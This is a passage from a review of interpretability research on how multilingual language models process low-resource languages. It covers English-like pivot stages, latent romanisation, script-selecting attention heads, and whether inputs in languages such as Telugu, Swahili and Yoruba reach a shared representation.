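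The uneven lists also distort the shares of individual languages. Chinese has only one accepted word per concept, even though Aya supports it. Shared spellings distort the shares too, because "animal" is correct in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and could count for any of them. The ranking of the languages below English is therefore much less reliable than the finding that there are many of them.

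### The effects of input and output languages

If the first step doesn't depend on the output language, intermediate accuracy should be about the same for every output language. It did vary much less than final accuracy. For Hindi input to Llama, intermediate accuracy averaged about 75% across output languages, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Final accuracy averaged 33.7%, with a standard deviation of nearly 24 points. So the model was roughly as likely to find the meaning of a Hindi word when the output language was Nepali as when it was German, but much less likely to produce the right Nepali word. The mix of languages in the middle layers also looked similar for every output language.

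The models' correct answers are also evidence for the two-step process. For 91.6% of Llama's correct answers and 92.6% of Aya's, at least one earlier layer had decoded to a correct word in a language other than the output language. A two-step process would produce this order, but the result doesn't establish that the later layers used the earlier word.

Bafna and colleagues conclude that the output language does have some effect on the first step, so a model with a perfect second step would still do worse in low-resource languages. With Spanish input, Aya's intermediate accuracy was 32.9 points higher for English output than for Amharic output. With Hindi input, it was 12 points higher for English than for Japanese, although Aya supports both. The scoring may explain part of English's advantage. A correct English word in a middle layer counts towards intermediate accuracy even when English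 is the output language, and English has several accepted words per concept while Amharic has one.

The input language made a large difference in Aya, whose intermediate accuracy averaged 84.6% for Spanish, 76.1% for Hindi and 25.3% for Telugu. Accuracy for Telugu was low even when the output language was French, which suggests that Aya often failed to identify the Telugu word's meaning. This leaves open whether such inputs reach a shared stage at all. Llama's intermediate accuracy for Telugu was about 69%, only about 6 points lower than for Hindi. Telugu presumably made up a larger share of Llama's training text than of Aya's.

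The TLP followed the same pattern. In Aya, it averaged 71.6% for Spanish input, 59.6% for Hindi and 17.5% for Telugu. In Llama, the averages were 68.0%, 58.2% and 52.1%. Across all 108 pairs, the second step accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. Excluding pairs with Telugu input or English output raises these shares to 100% and 90%.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a low-resource language is the model's input or its output. When Llama produces poor Marathi, it has probably identified the meaning but failed to express it. A wrong French word from Aya in response to Telugu probably means that the model never identified the meaning.

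### How far the design favours the result

If the English instructions added English to the middle layers, its share without that effect would be lower than 30.7% and 48.5%, and the case for a mixture would be stronger. But using English instructions for every output language could also have made the mixture look more stable across those languages than it would be with instructions in Marathi or Korean. Bafna and colleagues list the fact that they did not vary the instructions as a limitation.

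A more serious concern is that the two accuracies are scored differently. A middle-layer answer counts as correct if any of nine layers matches any of about 200 accepted words. The final answer has one layer and, for Marathi, an average of 2.3 accepted words. If nine layers each had an independent 10% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct for 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of items. Real layers are far from independent, because each one changes the hidden state only modestly, so the inflation from having nine attempts is smaller. It still raises intermediate accuracy, and therefore the TLP.

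Even under this generous measure, a match is good evidence that the hidden state carried something about the concept, because a model with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens would almost never produce one of 200 accepted words by chance. But a match doesn't show that the model had settled on the right answer, since the right meaning might appear in one layer and a wrong one in the next eight.

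Short word lists inflate the count of translation failures, and this bias grows as a language's resources shrink. The highest TLP was 82.3% for Aya, from Spanish to Catalan, and 91.1% for Llama, from Spanish to Marathi. The Catalan list averages 1.4 words per concept. If it accepts only "cotxe" for "car", the equally good "automòbil" is marked wrong. That error is then counted as a translation failure, since an earlier layer probably decoded to "car" in some language. Aya's final accuracy also dropped for Greek, a language it supports, and the Greek list averages only 2.7 words per concept. Human judgements of the final answers in a few of these languages would show how much of the barrier comes from the lists.

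Cognates could inflate the results for Spanish input. If a middle layer copied the Spanish word "animal", the copied word would match the English and Portuguese lists and count as correct. Copying a Telugu word can't produce such a match because no other language in the set uses the Telugu script. Copying might explain some of the gap between Spanish and Telugu, but not most of it, because Hindi also has a different script from most of the other languages and still reached 76.1% in Aya.

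A check with a larger model suggests that the second step is a real weakness. Bafna and colleagues repeated the test on four language pairs with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On average, its intermediate accuracy was about the same as the smaller model's, but its final accuracy was consistently higher. The improvement can't come from the word lists, which were the same. The extra parameters apparently helped the model more with writing the output language than with finding the meaning. The TLP therefore fell, but it remained high.

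The task limits how far these results extend, because translating one word involves almost no reasoning and the input already contains the meaning. A model that summarises a Yoruba news report has to keep track of many meanings and how they relate, and a lens that decodes single words may not reveal which languages it uses for that.

### Models trained on Japanese

Aya and Llama 3.1 differ in many ways besides their training languages, so comparing them is a loose test of whether the mix follows the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) makes a tighter comparison of three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers: Llama 2; Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

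The researchers used 166 words with counterparts in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. They chose words that are written differently in Japanese and Chinese, such as "原則" and "原则" (principle). They used the same tasks as the original Llama 2 experiments. The prompts contained a few examples and no instructions, so English instructions can't have influenced the middle layers.

The scoring was different, because Zhong and colleagues measured the probability of the whole word. They used the lens to read the probability of the word's first token, fed that token to the model, read the probability of the next one at the same layer, and multiplied the results:

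P(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens avoids the main weakness of first-token probability, because a first token shared with another word no longer counts as a full match. But it penalises words with many tokens. A single-token word with a probability of 0.3 scores higher than a three-token word whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6, because 0.6³ is about 0.22. Languages that the tokenizer splits into many pieces would therefore seem weaker in the middle layers than they are.

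| Model | Training text | Japanese output | French output | Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 100 billion tokens (90% Japanese, 10% English) | English and Japanese | English and Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | mainly Japanese | English above Japanese | Japanese above English |

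When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, English was almost absent from its middle layers. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models must process other languages through English. It is consistent with what Wu and colleagues found in Baichuan-2 and what Zhao and colleagues found in a Chinese version of Llama.

The Swallow results give some idea of how much text a language needs. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, including about 2 billion in Japanese, and Swallow's further training added 90 billion in Japanese, so Japanese makes up roughly 4% of Swallow's total training text. That was enough to give Japanese a noticeable probability in the middle layers, although English still had a higher probability on French and Chinese tasks. The Japanese text came last in training, which may have given it more influence than its share suggests.

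Most low-resource languages have far less text online than the threshold of ninety billion tokens, so a developer could not repeat the Swallow experiment in Yoruba and expect the middle layers to decode partly into Yoruba.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, it compares one model adapted from an English-centric model with one trained from scratch on a balanced mix of languages. When filling gaps in sentences in their own language, most of the adapted models still relied mainly on English, with their own language appearing in earlier layers. The models trained from scratch relied mainly on their own language and used very little English. Lucie-7B, a French model, was a partial exception because it sometimes gave the English word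 a higher probability. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to words spelled the same in both languages.

All of these languages have plenty of text. The experiments show that another high-resource language can replace English in the middle layers, but they don't include a model specialised in a language with little text.

### Several languages at once in Aya-23

The word counts from Aya left it unclear whether one hidden state can be close to several languages. Trinley and colleagues come closer to an answer by measuring the probabilities of words in 13 languages at every layer of the same model. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages had noticeable probabilities in layers 20 to 27. English remained the most probable, but the group also included Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language.

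On the same task, English led in every layer of Llama 3.1 except the last few, where Chinese led. Other languages barely appeared. Chinese led in most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2, which its developers adapted to Chinese. Across 54 translation tasks, Aya's probabilities differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages. Aya supports all of those that Trinley and colleagues name, such as German, Korean and Italian.

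This supports the mixture view, but results from English-to-Chinese translation are hard to interpret. English was both the input language and the suspected pivot, so its high probability in the middle layers could have more than one cause. Japanese and Chinese also share many characters, so some of the probability assigned to Japanese might come from the model already computing the Chinese answer. Trinley and colleagues reduced this problem by using word lists designed to avoid shared tokens between languages. It would be stronger evidence if Japanese appeared in a translation from Spanish to German.

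They also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on decoding words. They replaced some of the words in French and Chinese sentences with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean words. For each combination, they identified the most active neurons, ignored those that every combination shared, and measured how much the remaining sets overlapped. The French-based sentences had the greater overlap in all three models. If the models' internal organisation simply followed their training data, the Chinese-based sentences should have had the greater overlap in Chinese-LLaMA-2.

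The differences were tiny, averaging 0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. French also shares an alphabet with three of the five partner languages, while Chinese shares characters only with Japanese. Trinley and colleagues take the result to mean that similarity between languages and scripts matters more than the composition of the training data. This is modest evidence against a mixture that depends only on the amount of text.

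### Whether the mix depends on the output language

The studies disagree on one of the mixture view's predictions. Bafna and colleagues found roughly the same mix for every output language, but in LLM-jp, Zhong and colleagues found more Japanese than English before Chinese output and more English than Japanese before French output. They conclude that a model relies more on whichever of its strong languages is closer to the output language. Their later paper finds that, in translation, the earlier layers rely more on the strong language closer to the input, and the later layers on the one closer to the output.

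One result from Zhong and colleagues is the reverse of what similarity would predict. In Swallow's translations between French and Chinese, Japanese had a higher probability when the output language was French than when it was Chinese. They suggest that Swallow's training text may have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but they could not check this.

Differences in method might explain much of the disagreement. Bafna and colleagues wrote every instruction in English, which may have kept the mix of languages stable, while Zhong and colleagues used examples without instructions. LLM-jp also has only two strong languages, one of which shares characters with Chinese, so any preference for a related language would be easy to see. In Aya, such a preference would be spread over more than 20 supported languages, and a comparison of whole distributions might not reveal it. Running the French-to-Chinese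 prompts from the LLM-jp experiment on Aya, with and without an English instruction, would separate these explanations.

### A larger relative as the pivot

If models do tend to use a well-supported language close to the output language, they might process a low-resource language through a larger relative, such as Marathi through Hindi, Estonian through Finnish, or Catalan through Spanish. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, so the last step into Marathi should be easier from Hindi than from English. Marathi text from such a model would then contain traces of Hindi rather than English, which would change the influences users should look for.

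None of these experiments shows a low-resource language taking such a route. The closest case is LLM-jp, whose middle layers favour Japanese when the model outputs Chinese. Chinese is a low-resource language for this model, whose listed training text was half English and half Japanese. But Chinese and Japanese are not related, although they share characters and many words built from them. Even test words with different spellings can overlap. The Japanese and Chinese words for "principle", 原則 and 原则, begin with the same character, as do the words for "music", 音楽 and 音乐, so a layer that favours the first character of the Chinese word also raises the score of the Japanese one.

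The best evidence on Marathi suggests that Llama and Aya do not process it through Hindi. If they did, Hindi words should be unusually common in the middle layers when Marathi is the output language, but Bafna and colleagues found a similar mix of languages for every output language. However, their design would detect only a strong effect, because the mix for each output language is an average over three input languages, and the scoring excludes Hindi words when the input is Hindi. Many words are also the same or nearly the same in Hindi and Marathi, which makes it hard to tell which language a layer has produced.

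Single examples can't distinguish a route through a neighbouring language from a general mixture that happens to include it. The Persian word that appeared on the way from Spanish to Uzbek could reflect the many words Uzbek has borrowed from Persian. But the Vietnamese word for "slow" also appeared on the way to Uzbek, and Vietnamese has no such connection with Uzbek.

A direct test would use concepts for which Hindi and Marathi have clearly different words, such as "cat" ("बिल्ली" in Hindi and "मांजर" in Marathi). Researchers could have a model translate these concepts from Spanish into Marathi and into Swahili, and compare how often the Hindi word appears in the middle layers. If it appeared more often before Marathi, the reason might still be that the two languages share a script and the model is preparing to write it. Estonian and Finnish avoid this problem because both use the Latin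 alphabet, as do English and most of the other candidates. The word lists that Trinley and colleagues used already include both languages, so the comparison would need little new data, though it would need a model that handles Finnish well.

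## The case for a Latin-script intermediate form

The intermediate stages considered so far all consist of words from another language. A model could instead pass through a romanised version of the right word (spelled in Latin letters), such as "darwaza" before the Hindi "दरवाजा" (door). In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found romanised fragments in the later layers of several models and called this latent romanisation.

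### Latin letters that are not English

Researchers can easily mistake romanised words for English, and so overestimate how much English appears in the English-like stage. For example, if the lens decoded 100 hidden states into 50 English words, 20 romanised Hindi words and 30 Hindi words in Devanagari, counting every Latin-script word as English would give 70% English instead of 50%.

Short fragments make the mistake more likely. When Llama 2 translated the French word for "flower" into romanised Malayalam, the lens showed "push" and "poo". These are the beginning of "pushpam" and the whole of "poo", both Malayalam words for flower. But "push" and "poo" are also English words, and a token doesn't indicate which language it came from.

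Some methods are more prone to this error than others. *LinguaMap* (2026) rebuilds words from the decoded tokens and gives them to a program that guesses the language from character statistics. Such programs struggle with romanised text, which *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) describes as much harder to identify than text in native scripts. The two-way split in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* could also count romanised Japanese as English. Tracking one correct English word, as Wendler and colleagues did, may still produce the error, because "darwaza" and "door" share a first letter.

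In the Nynorsk translations in *Language Defaults Before Content*, Latin-script tokens already had a combined probability of 0.56 at layer 16, while English function words were still close to zero. Romanisation doesn't explain most of this gap, because function words are a small part of English and Nynorsk itself uses the Latin alphabet. But the gap shows that a high probability for Latin-script tokens is poor evidence of English.

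### From "porte" to "दरवाजा"

In their main example, Saji and colleagues prompt Llama 2 7B to translate the French "porte" (door) into Hindi. The model generates Devanagari roughly one character at a time, so they could apply the lens at each step of the word. Between layers 20 and 29, they found the fragments "w", "aza", "azz" and "j", and the vowels "a", "eh" and "i". Devanagari characters then replaced them.

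The romanised fragments appeared only intermittently, and the ones with consonants all correspond to the second half of "darwaza". This looks more like a model that has already started writing the Hindi word and is predicting the next letters than one that forms the whole romanised word and then converts it.

With a similar prompt, for translation from French to Arabic, English tokens appear first and romanised ones later. The Arabic word for "door" is "باب", romanised as "bab". At one step in the middle of the word, the 13B model's top token was an English word such as "door" or "gates" in most of the layers shown. It changed to "abs" and "ab" around layers 34 to 36, and then to an Arabic letter.

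### How often romanised tokens appear

To measure how common this is, Saji and colleagues tested Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. They used Llama 2, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B, with the same translation, repetition and cloze tasks as in the original Llama 2 experiments. They romanised each correct answer and searched the model's last ten layers for matching tokens. A match could be the whole romanised word or its beginning at the first step of a word, the whole word or its ending at the last step, and any part of the word in between. A layer counted as romanised at a given step if the lens gave at least one matching token a probability above 0.1. They dropped words whose romanised tokens overlapped with those of the English or native-script word, a rule that would exclude "darwaza" and "door".

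When Gemma 2 translated from English, six of the seven languages, all but Chinese, showed latent romanisation. Depending on the layer and language, romanised tokens appeared above the threshold for 0–1% of first subwords and, in most languages, 0–20% of last subwords. Individual prompts in Greek, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic gave similar patterns, but these examples are too few to establish how often romanisation happens in those languages.

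The scoring could undercount or overcount romanised forms. It requires a single token with a probability above 0.1, so four romanised fragments at 0.08 each would not count, although they total 0.32. Very short fragments can also match by accident. For example, "a" is an ending of "darwaza" but also an English article, and the overlap rule would not exclude it because it compares the romanised word only with its own English translation. Counting fragments of an unrelated Hindi word at the same steps would show how many matches are accidental.

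Saji and colleagues suggest that the start of a word is harder for the model to predict than the end. When the model can predict the next piece confidently, it might do so in earlier layers and represent the piece in Latin letters until the final layers convert it to the native script. Romanised tokens were most common in the repetition task, where the model only has to copy, which fits this explanation. By the last step, the model's input also includes the earlier part of the Hindi word, so it mainly has to finish the spelling.

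### Whether both scripts lead to the same concept

If romanisation connects concepts to native scripts, a model should be able to get the same concept from a word's romanised or native spelling. Saji and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 with activation patching. Suppose one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the Malayalam word for "sun", and another for that of the Hindi word for "elephant". The researchers replaced the hidden states at the end of the Malayalam word, from a chosen layer onwards, with those at the end of the Hindi word. If the model then answers "elefante", the transferred states carried the concept of an elephant.

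They did this once with Hindi in Devanagari and once with romanised Hindi, and then with averages over several Indian languages. The probability of the transferred concept in Italian was almost the same for both scripts at every layer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, stayed below 0.01 across 200 samples. So for simple words, the model extracts much the same concept from both spellings. But this doesn't mean that the model turns Devanagari input into a Latin-script form, because both spellings could lead directly to a concept that has no spelling.

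*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge the urgency of real WhatsApp messages sent to a maternal health organisation in India. Every model did worse on romanised messages than on native-script ones. Converting the romanised messages back to native script raised one Qwen model's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 70.5 to 78.0, about the same as its score on native-script messages. So the Latin alphabet is not generally easier for models to read. If it does help them, it is more likely to help when they write.

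Two studies seem to disagree about how much models' internal units overlap between scripts. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) identified units that respond mainly to one language and measured the overlap between two sets of them as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Native and romanised versions of the same text typically had an overlap below 0.3, and romanised text had almost none with English. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared Serbian sentences in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, both of which Serbian speakers use every day. The same sentence in the two alphabets had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

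The difference probably comes from what each study counted. Karne included every active feature, many of which may represent meaning, while Verma and colleagues selected language-specific units, which leaves out most of what languages share. So a model could have shared features for "door" and separate ones for Devanagari and romanised Hindi. The near-zero overlap with English also suggests that the model does not process romanised Hindi simply as English, even though both use the same letters.

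### Evidence from transliteration and script switching

*The Latin Substrate*, published in May 2026, extends the case to transliteration, in which a model changes a word's script but not its language. Saji co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent replication. Its lens experiments used Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere. The models converted about 130 Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters.

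When Llama 2 transliterated "kaduva", the Malayalam word for "tiger", into Devanagari, the Latin-script fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared between layers 20 and 40. Neither the input nor the output used Latin letters, and translating the word into English would not have helped. Across the word list, romanised tokens appeared more often than in the earlier translation, repetition and cloze experiments. This would be expected if latent romanisation represents sound and spelling, because transliteration requires little else.

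The paper treats these lens results as evidence of what researchers can decode, not as direct evidence of cause, so it adds interventions. The first changes the model's hidden states. The researchers averaged the hidden states for 900 sentences in native script and for the same sentences in Latin letters, then added the difference to every layer while the model was writing. For example, the model answered a Hindi question about time management in romanised Hindi and still gave advice on time management.

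A single direction, averaged from Hindi and Arabic, also moved text in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. The reverse direction pushed text towards different scripts, sometimes Polish towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic. The models therefore seem to have a general distinction between Latin and non-Latin writing.

The researchers also looked for the components that choose the script. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information between token positions, and the 8B version of Llama 3.1 has 1,024 of them. The researchers ran this model on parallel native-script and romanised prompts and exchanged the outputs of individual heads. Five heads, most of them in late layers, had particularly strong effects for Hindi:

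| Intervention | From Latin letters to Devanagari | From Devanagari to Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Replace five heads' outputs at the first generated token | 36% of prompts | 4% |
| Replace them at every generated token | 100% | 77% |
| Silence the top ten heads | 0% | 20% |

Replacing the outputs of five random heads had no effect. The chosen heads also worked for most of the other languages tested, including Russian and Greek, though the effects were weaker in some larger models.

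These results are good evidence that a few heads help to select non-Latin scripts. They also suggest that Latin letters are a fallback, since silencing the heads switched some answers to Latin letters and none away from them. Patching experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* found a related default to English and other well-supported Latin-script languages. But the fallback is limited, because 80% of the answers stayed in Devanagari even with the ten heads silenced.

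None of these interventions shows that the model builds Devanagari words from romanised ones. A switch that selects the script could work equally well on a concept or on a representation of sound. A more direct test would be to replace the representation of one romanised fragment with that of another, such as "aza" with "ika", and check whether the Devanagari letters change to match.

### A later step, not a rival to English

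Latent romanisation doesn't seem to compete much with the English-like stage, because romanised words mostly don't appear where the lens finds English. Saji and colleagues found romanised tokens in the last six or seven layers, while English words appeared from the middle layers onwards. Romanised tokens were almost absent at the first subword, where the model has to choose a word for the concept. So romanisation looks like an occasional step between choosing a word and writing it in its native script.

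Another of their experiments supports this order. They asked models to translate French words into Indian languages, either in native script or in Latin letters. In Gemma 2, tokens of native-script answers appeared from layer 40, close to the end, and romanised answers appeared one or two layers earlier. In both cases, English words appeared first. If Latin script were an alternative to the English-like stage, English words would be unlikely to appear first when the model was about to answer in romanised Tamil.

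The one- or two-layer lead is weaker evidence that native-script answers pass through a romanised form. The researchers changed the script they asked for, so the romanised tokens were the requested output, not an intermediate step. Latin-script fragments might appear earlier because the model has had much more training in predicting them.

This order also limits how wrong earlier counts of English are likely to be. A careless count could be badly wrong in the last few layers before Hindi or Telugu output, but it should be less affected in the middle layers, which provide the main evidence for an English-like stage. However, Saji and colleagues chose the last ten layers because romanised fragments were visible there, so they did not measure how rare the fragments are in earlier layers.

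### Romanised text in the training data

A model can hardly produce romanised Telugu unless it has learned how Telugu sounds map to Latin letters. In Khullar and colleagues' sample, more than four in five Hindi messages and nearly three in four Telugu messages were in Latin letters, but large web collections often leave such text out. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* reports that mC4, a widely used multilingual collection, contains romanised text in only one South Asian language, Hindi.

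If latent romanisation depended mainly on the amount of romanised text, it should be much stronger for Hindi than for Gujarati or Malayalam. Saji and colleagues found it in all three but did not explain the differences between languages. English text may also teach models some romanisation, since it contains many Indian names in Latin letters.

Models write romanised Hindi better than romanised Telugu or Kannada. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate the output of four models. The average scores were 9.4 out of 12 for Hindi, 7.1 for Kannada and 6.9 for Telugu, though each language had only one rater. The researchers link Hindi's lead on automatic measures to its larger supply of romanised text, but the models may know Hindi better in any script.

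Chinese is the hardest case to explain by training data alone. Saji and colleagues suggest that it showed no latent romanisation because its characters don't spell out sounds and because models have plenty of Chinese text. A lack of knowledge about pronunciation is an unlikely reason, at least in some models. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, recovered the sounds of characters from the hidden states of Qwen models, but did not test Llama or Gemma. Passing through pinyin, the standard romanisation, would also lose information. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) gives the example of 他 (he) and 她 (she), which are both "tā" in pinyin, so a model that kept only the pinyin could not determine which character to write.

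Tokenisation may also explain the Chinese result. Romanised tokens were rare at the first subword in every language, and many common Chinese words are single tokens, so they have no later subwords at which romanised tokens could become common. Comparing single-token and multi-token Chinese words would test this.

Tokenization could matter for the Indian languages too. Saji and colleagues suggest that latent romanisation may help models with scripts that need many tokens per word. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that, on one older tokenizer, romanised South Asian text needed only 25% to 53% as many tokens as native-script text. On the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model designed for Indian languages, romanised text needed 55% to 86% more tokens than native-script text in nine of those languages. If high token counts cause latent romanisation, it should be much rarer in Sarvam-1.

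There is almost no evidence for languages that people rarely romanise. *The Latin Substrate* acknowledges that all the languages it tested have established romanisation conventions and a substantial presence in training data. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a training set that includes machine-made romanised versions of text in 12 Indian languages and counts their tokens separately. Developers could now separate the effect of romanised text from that of the language as a whole by training two otherwise identical models, one with the romanised portion and one without. The comparison would show whether that text makes romanised fragments more common before native-script output.

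## The case that some inputs reach no shared stage

The accounts so far describe what a model does after it has represented an input's meaning, but it may never represent the meaning of some inputs. For about three quarters of Telugu words, no middle layer of Aya decoded to a correct word in any language, and the smallest Llama 2 filled none of the gaps in Estonian sentences. According to the fourth position, the model was trained on too little text in these languages to map their words to any shared representation, so its later layers have nothing to translate or reason about.

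An input may reach no shared stage because the model fails to work out what it means, or because the model works out the meaning but holds it in a form that it uses only for that language. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes an extreme version of the second case, in which a model learns and stores a separate copy of the same structure for each language. The model learns each copy only from that language's text, which puts languages with little text at a disadvantage. Such a model might answer simple questions in Yoruba but still be unable to use what it learned from English.

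### Answer choices scored layer by layer

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, looked for separate language "subspaces" in three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three test sets. The largest, Belebele, tests reading comprehension in 122 languages, many of them low-resource. The others cover general knowledge in 15 languages and common sense in 10.

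At every fourth layer, the researchers used the logit lens to score the full text of each answer choice, multiplying its tokens' probabilities as Zhong and colleagues did and adjusting for length. They did this for the answers in the language of the question and for their English translations, and compared the two:

log [ p(answers in the question's language) / p(answers in English) ]

A positive value means the layer is closer to the question's language, and a negative value means it is closer to English. In the smaller models, the value was positive in the early layers, negative in the middle and positive again near the output, which is roughly what we would expect if they passed through an English-like stage. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the layers from 22 onwards were closer to the question's language, and the larger Qwen models also tended away from English. The English versions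 of the answers gave more accurate and more stable predictions in most cases.

Leaning away from English often went with worse results. On the common-sense questions, the ratio correlated with accuracy across languages at about −0.9 in all three Qwen models. But on Belebele, it correlated with how consistently a language's answers matched those in other languages at only −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model and zero in the largest. Belebele, the test set with the most low-resource languages, therefore gives the weakest support for the idea that separate subspaces cause inconsistent answers.

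The scoring also favours the question's language. The prompt lists the answer choices in that language but not in English, so the model can raise their probability by copying them. Copying helps most with words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, because the later pieces are easy to predict once the model has the first few. This bias would explain the difference between small and large models only if large models start copying in earlier layers, which they might. Removing the choices from the prompt would test for this bias.

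These ratios are averages over many languages, so they don't show what happens to Yoruba in particular. Lim and colleagues also mapped the hidden states for 50 Belebele questions in several languages in two dimensions. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38, but Yoruba stayed separate throughout. On the general-knowledge questions, even the larger models could not answer questions in Yoruba that they could answer in other languages.

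Yoruba may still reach the shared stage even though its representations are separate from those of other languages. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, also found that the representations of low-resource languages differ more from English in their structure than those of other languages do. But a model can represent a language separately and still handle it competently. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports clear language clusters for Spanish, Portuguese and French in a small Llama model that officially supports all three. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so some can record the language while others carry a meaning that languages share.

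An intervention by Lim and colleagues gives better evidence on whether the meaning is present. They took the average difference between the hidden states for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added it to the hidden state at the end of new questions. Accuracy rose in the smallest Gemma model. On Belebele, the languages that gained most were low-scoring ones written in Latin script. Since every question in a language received the same vector, the vector can't have supplied the answers. The model must already have held some of the relevant information without using it well. The vector might instead have helped the model follow the answer format, which required a letter. The gains were also smaller in larger models. Still, the result is hard to explain if the model had understood nothing.

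### Mathematical reasoning in Swahili and Telugu

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* examines how early in its reasoning a model has an answer, using three Qwen models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models worked through 250 school maths problems in each of 11 languages, writing out their reasoning in the language of the problem. The researchers cut this reasoning off at different points and made the model give a number immediately. Averaged over all the cut-off points, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 in English, 0.39 in Telugu and 0.38 in Swahili. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.52, 0.24 and 0.10 in the same languages.

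The correct answer's rank followed much the same curve across layers in every language, so the layer at which the answer became probable did not depend on a language's resources. This counts against the fourth position, because the curve for Swahili problems should look different if they never reached the stage that English ones do.

This evidence counts for less if the curve shows when the model predicts any digit rather than when it settles on the correct one. The researchers tracked only the first token of the answer, and Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. All ten digits should therefore rise in the ranking once the prompt calls for a number, whether or not the model has understood the problem. Comparing the correct digit with the other nine would show when the model settles on an answer.

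The hidden states differ by language. For German problems, they resembled those for the English versions almost as much when the model failed as when it succeeded. For Thai, the resemblance was stronger when the model succeeded. For Swahili, it was weak in both cases. If the model solved Swahili problems by bringing them into an English-like stage, the hidden states for solved problems should resemble the English ones more than those for unsolved problems do. The result fits a separate route through Swahili better, although the hidden states were measured at the end of text written in Swahili, which probably lowers the resemblance by itself.

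The models sometimes gave the correct answer with no written reasoning. They may have worked it out internally, or they may have remembered it, because these problems have been public for years. To find out which, the researchers took the problems each model had solved this way and changed one number, which should normally change the answer. The table shows how often each model still gave the old answer, again without written reasoning.

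| Model size | English | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 40% | 52% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 39% | 47% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 33% | 37% |

These are upper limits, since about a tenth of the edited problems kept the same answer by accident. Even so, up to half of the smallest model's apparent internal reasoning in Swahili may have been memory. If so, even its low Swahili score overstates how much Swahili it understands. The largest model's rate for Swahili, by contrast, is close to its rate for English, and when the researchers reworded the problems without changing their meaning, it solved 83% in Swahili and 81% in English. It evidently understands some Swahili problems well, though the test includes only problems it had already solved.

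If a model learned an answer from the English version of a problem and recalls it when given the Swahili version, it has connected the two, so recall isn't necessarily evidence against a shared stage. Recall would bypass a shared stage only if the model had memorised the problem in Swahili.

### A probe transferred from English to African languages

Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, tested whether Gemma 4 31B arranges information the same way across languages. They combined 37 sentence templates with 44 names of cities, languages, foods and landmarks, and had Gemini 3 Pro translate the resulting 1,628 sentences into nine African languages, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a sentence to get one vector per sentence at each layer.

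They then trained a linear probe on the English vectors to predict which of the four types of thing a sentence was about, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. They tested it only on names that it had not seen in training. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are some of the results at layer 19 of 60, with a second measure of similarity to English:

| Language | Accuracy of the English-trained probe | Correlation with English (SVCCA) |
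|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 0.69 |
| Swahili | 61% | 0.69 |
| Finnish | 55% | 0.68 |
| Amharic | 54% | 0.69 |
| Quechua | 51% | 0.62 |
| Hausa | 44% | 0.69 |
| Igbo | 33% | 0.68 |
| Yoruba | 26% | 0.68 |

The African languages don't form a consistently separate group. Swahili scored above Finnish, while Yoruba scored far below Quechua. The amount of training text, tokenization, and the quality of the machine translations, which nobody independently checked, might each explain the order.

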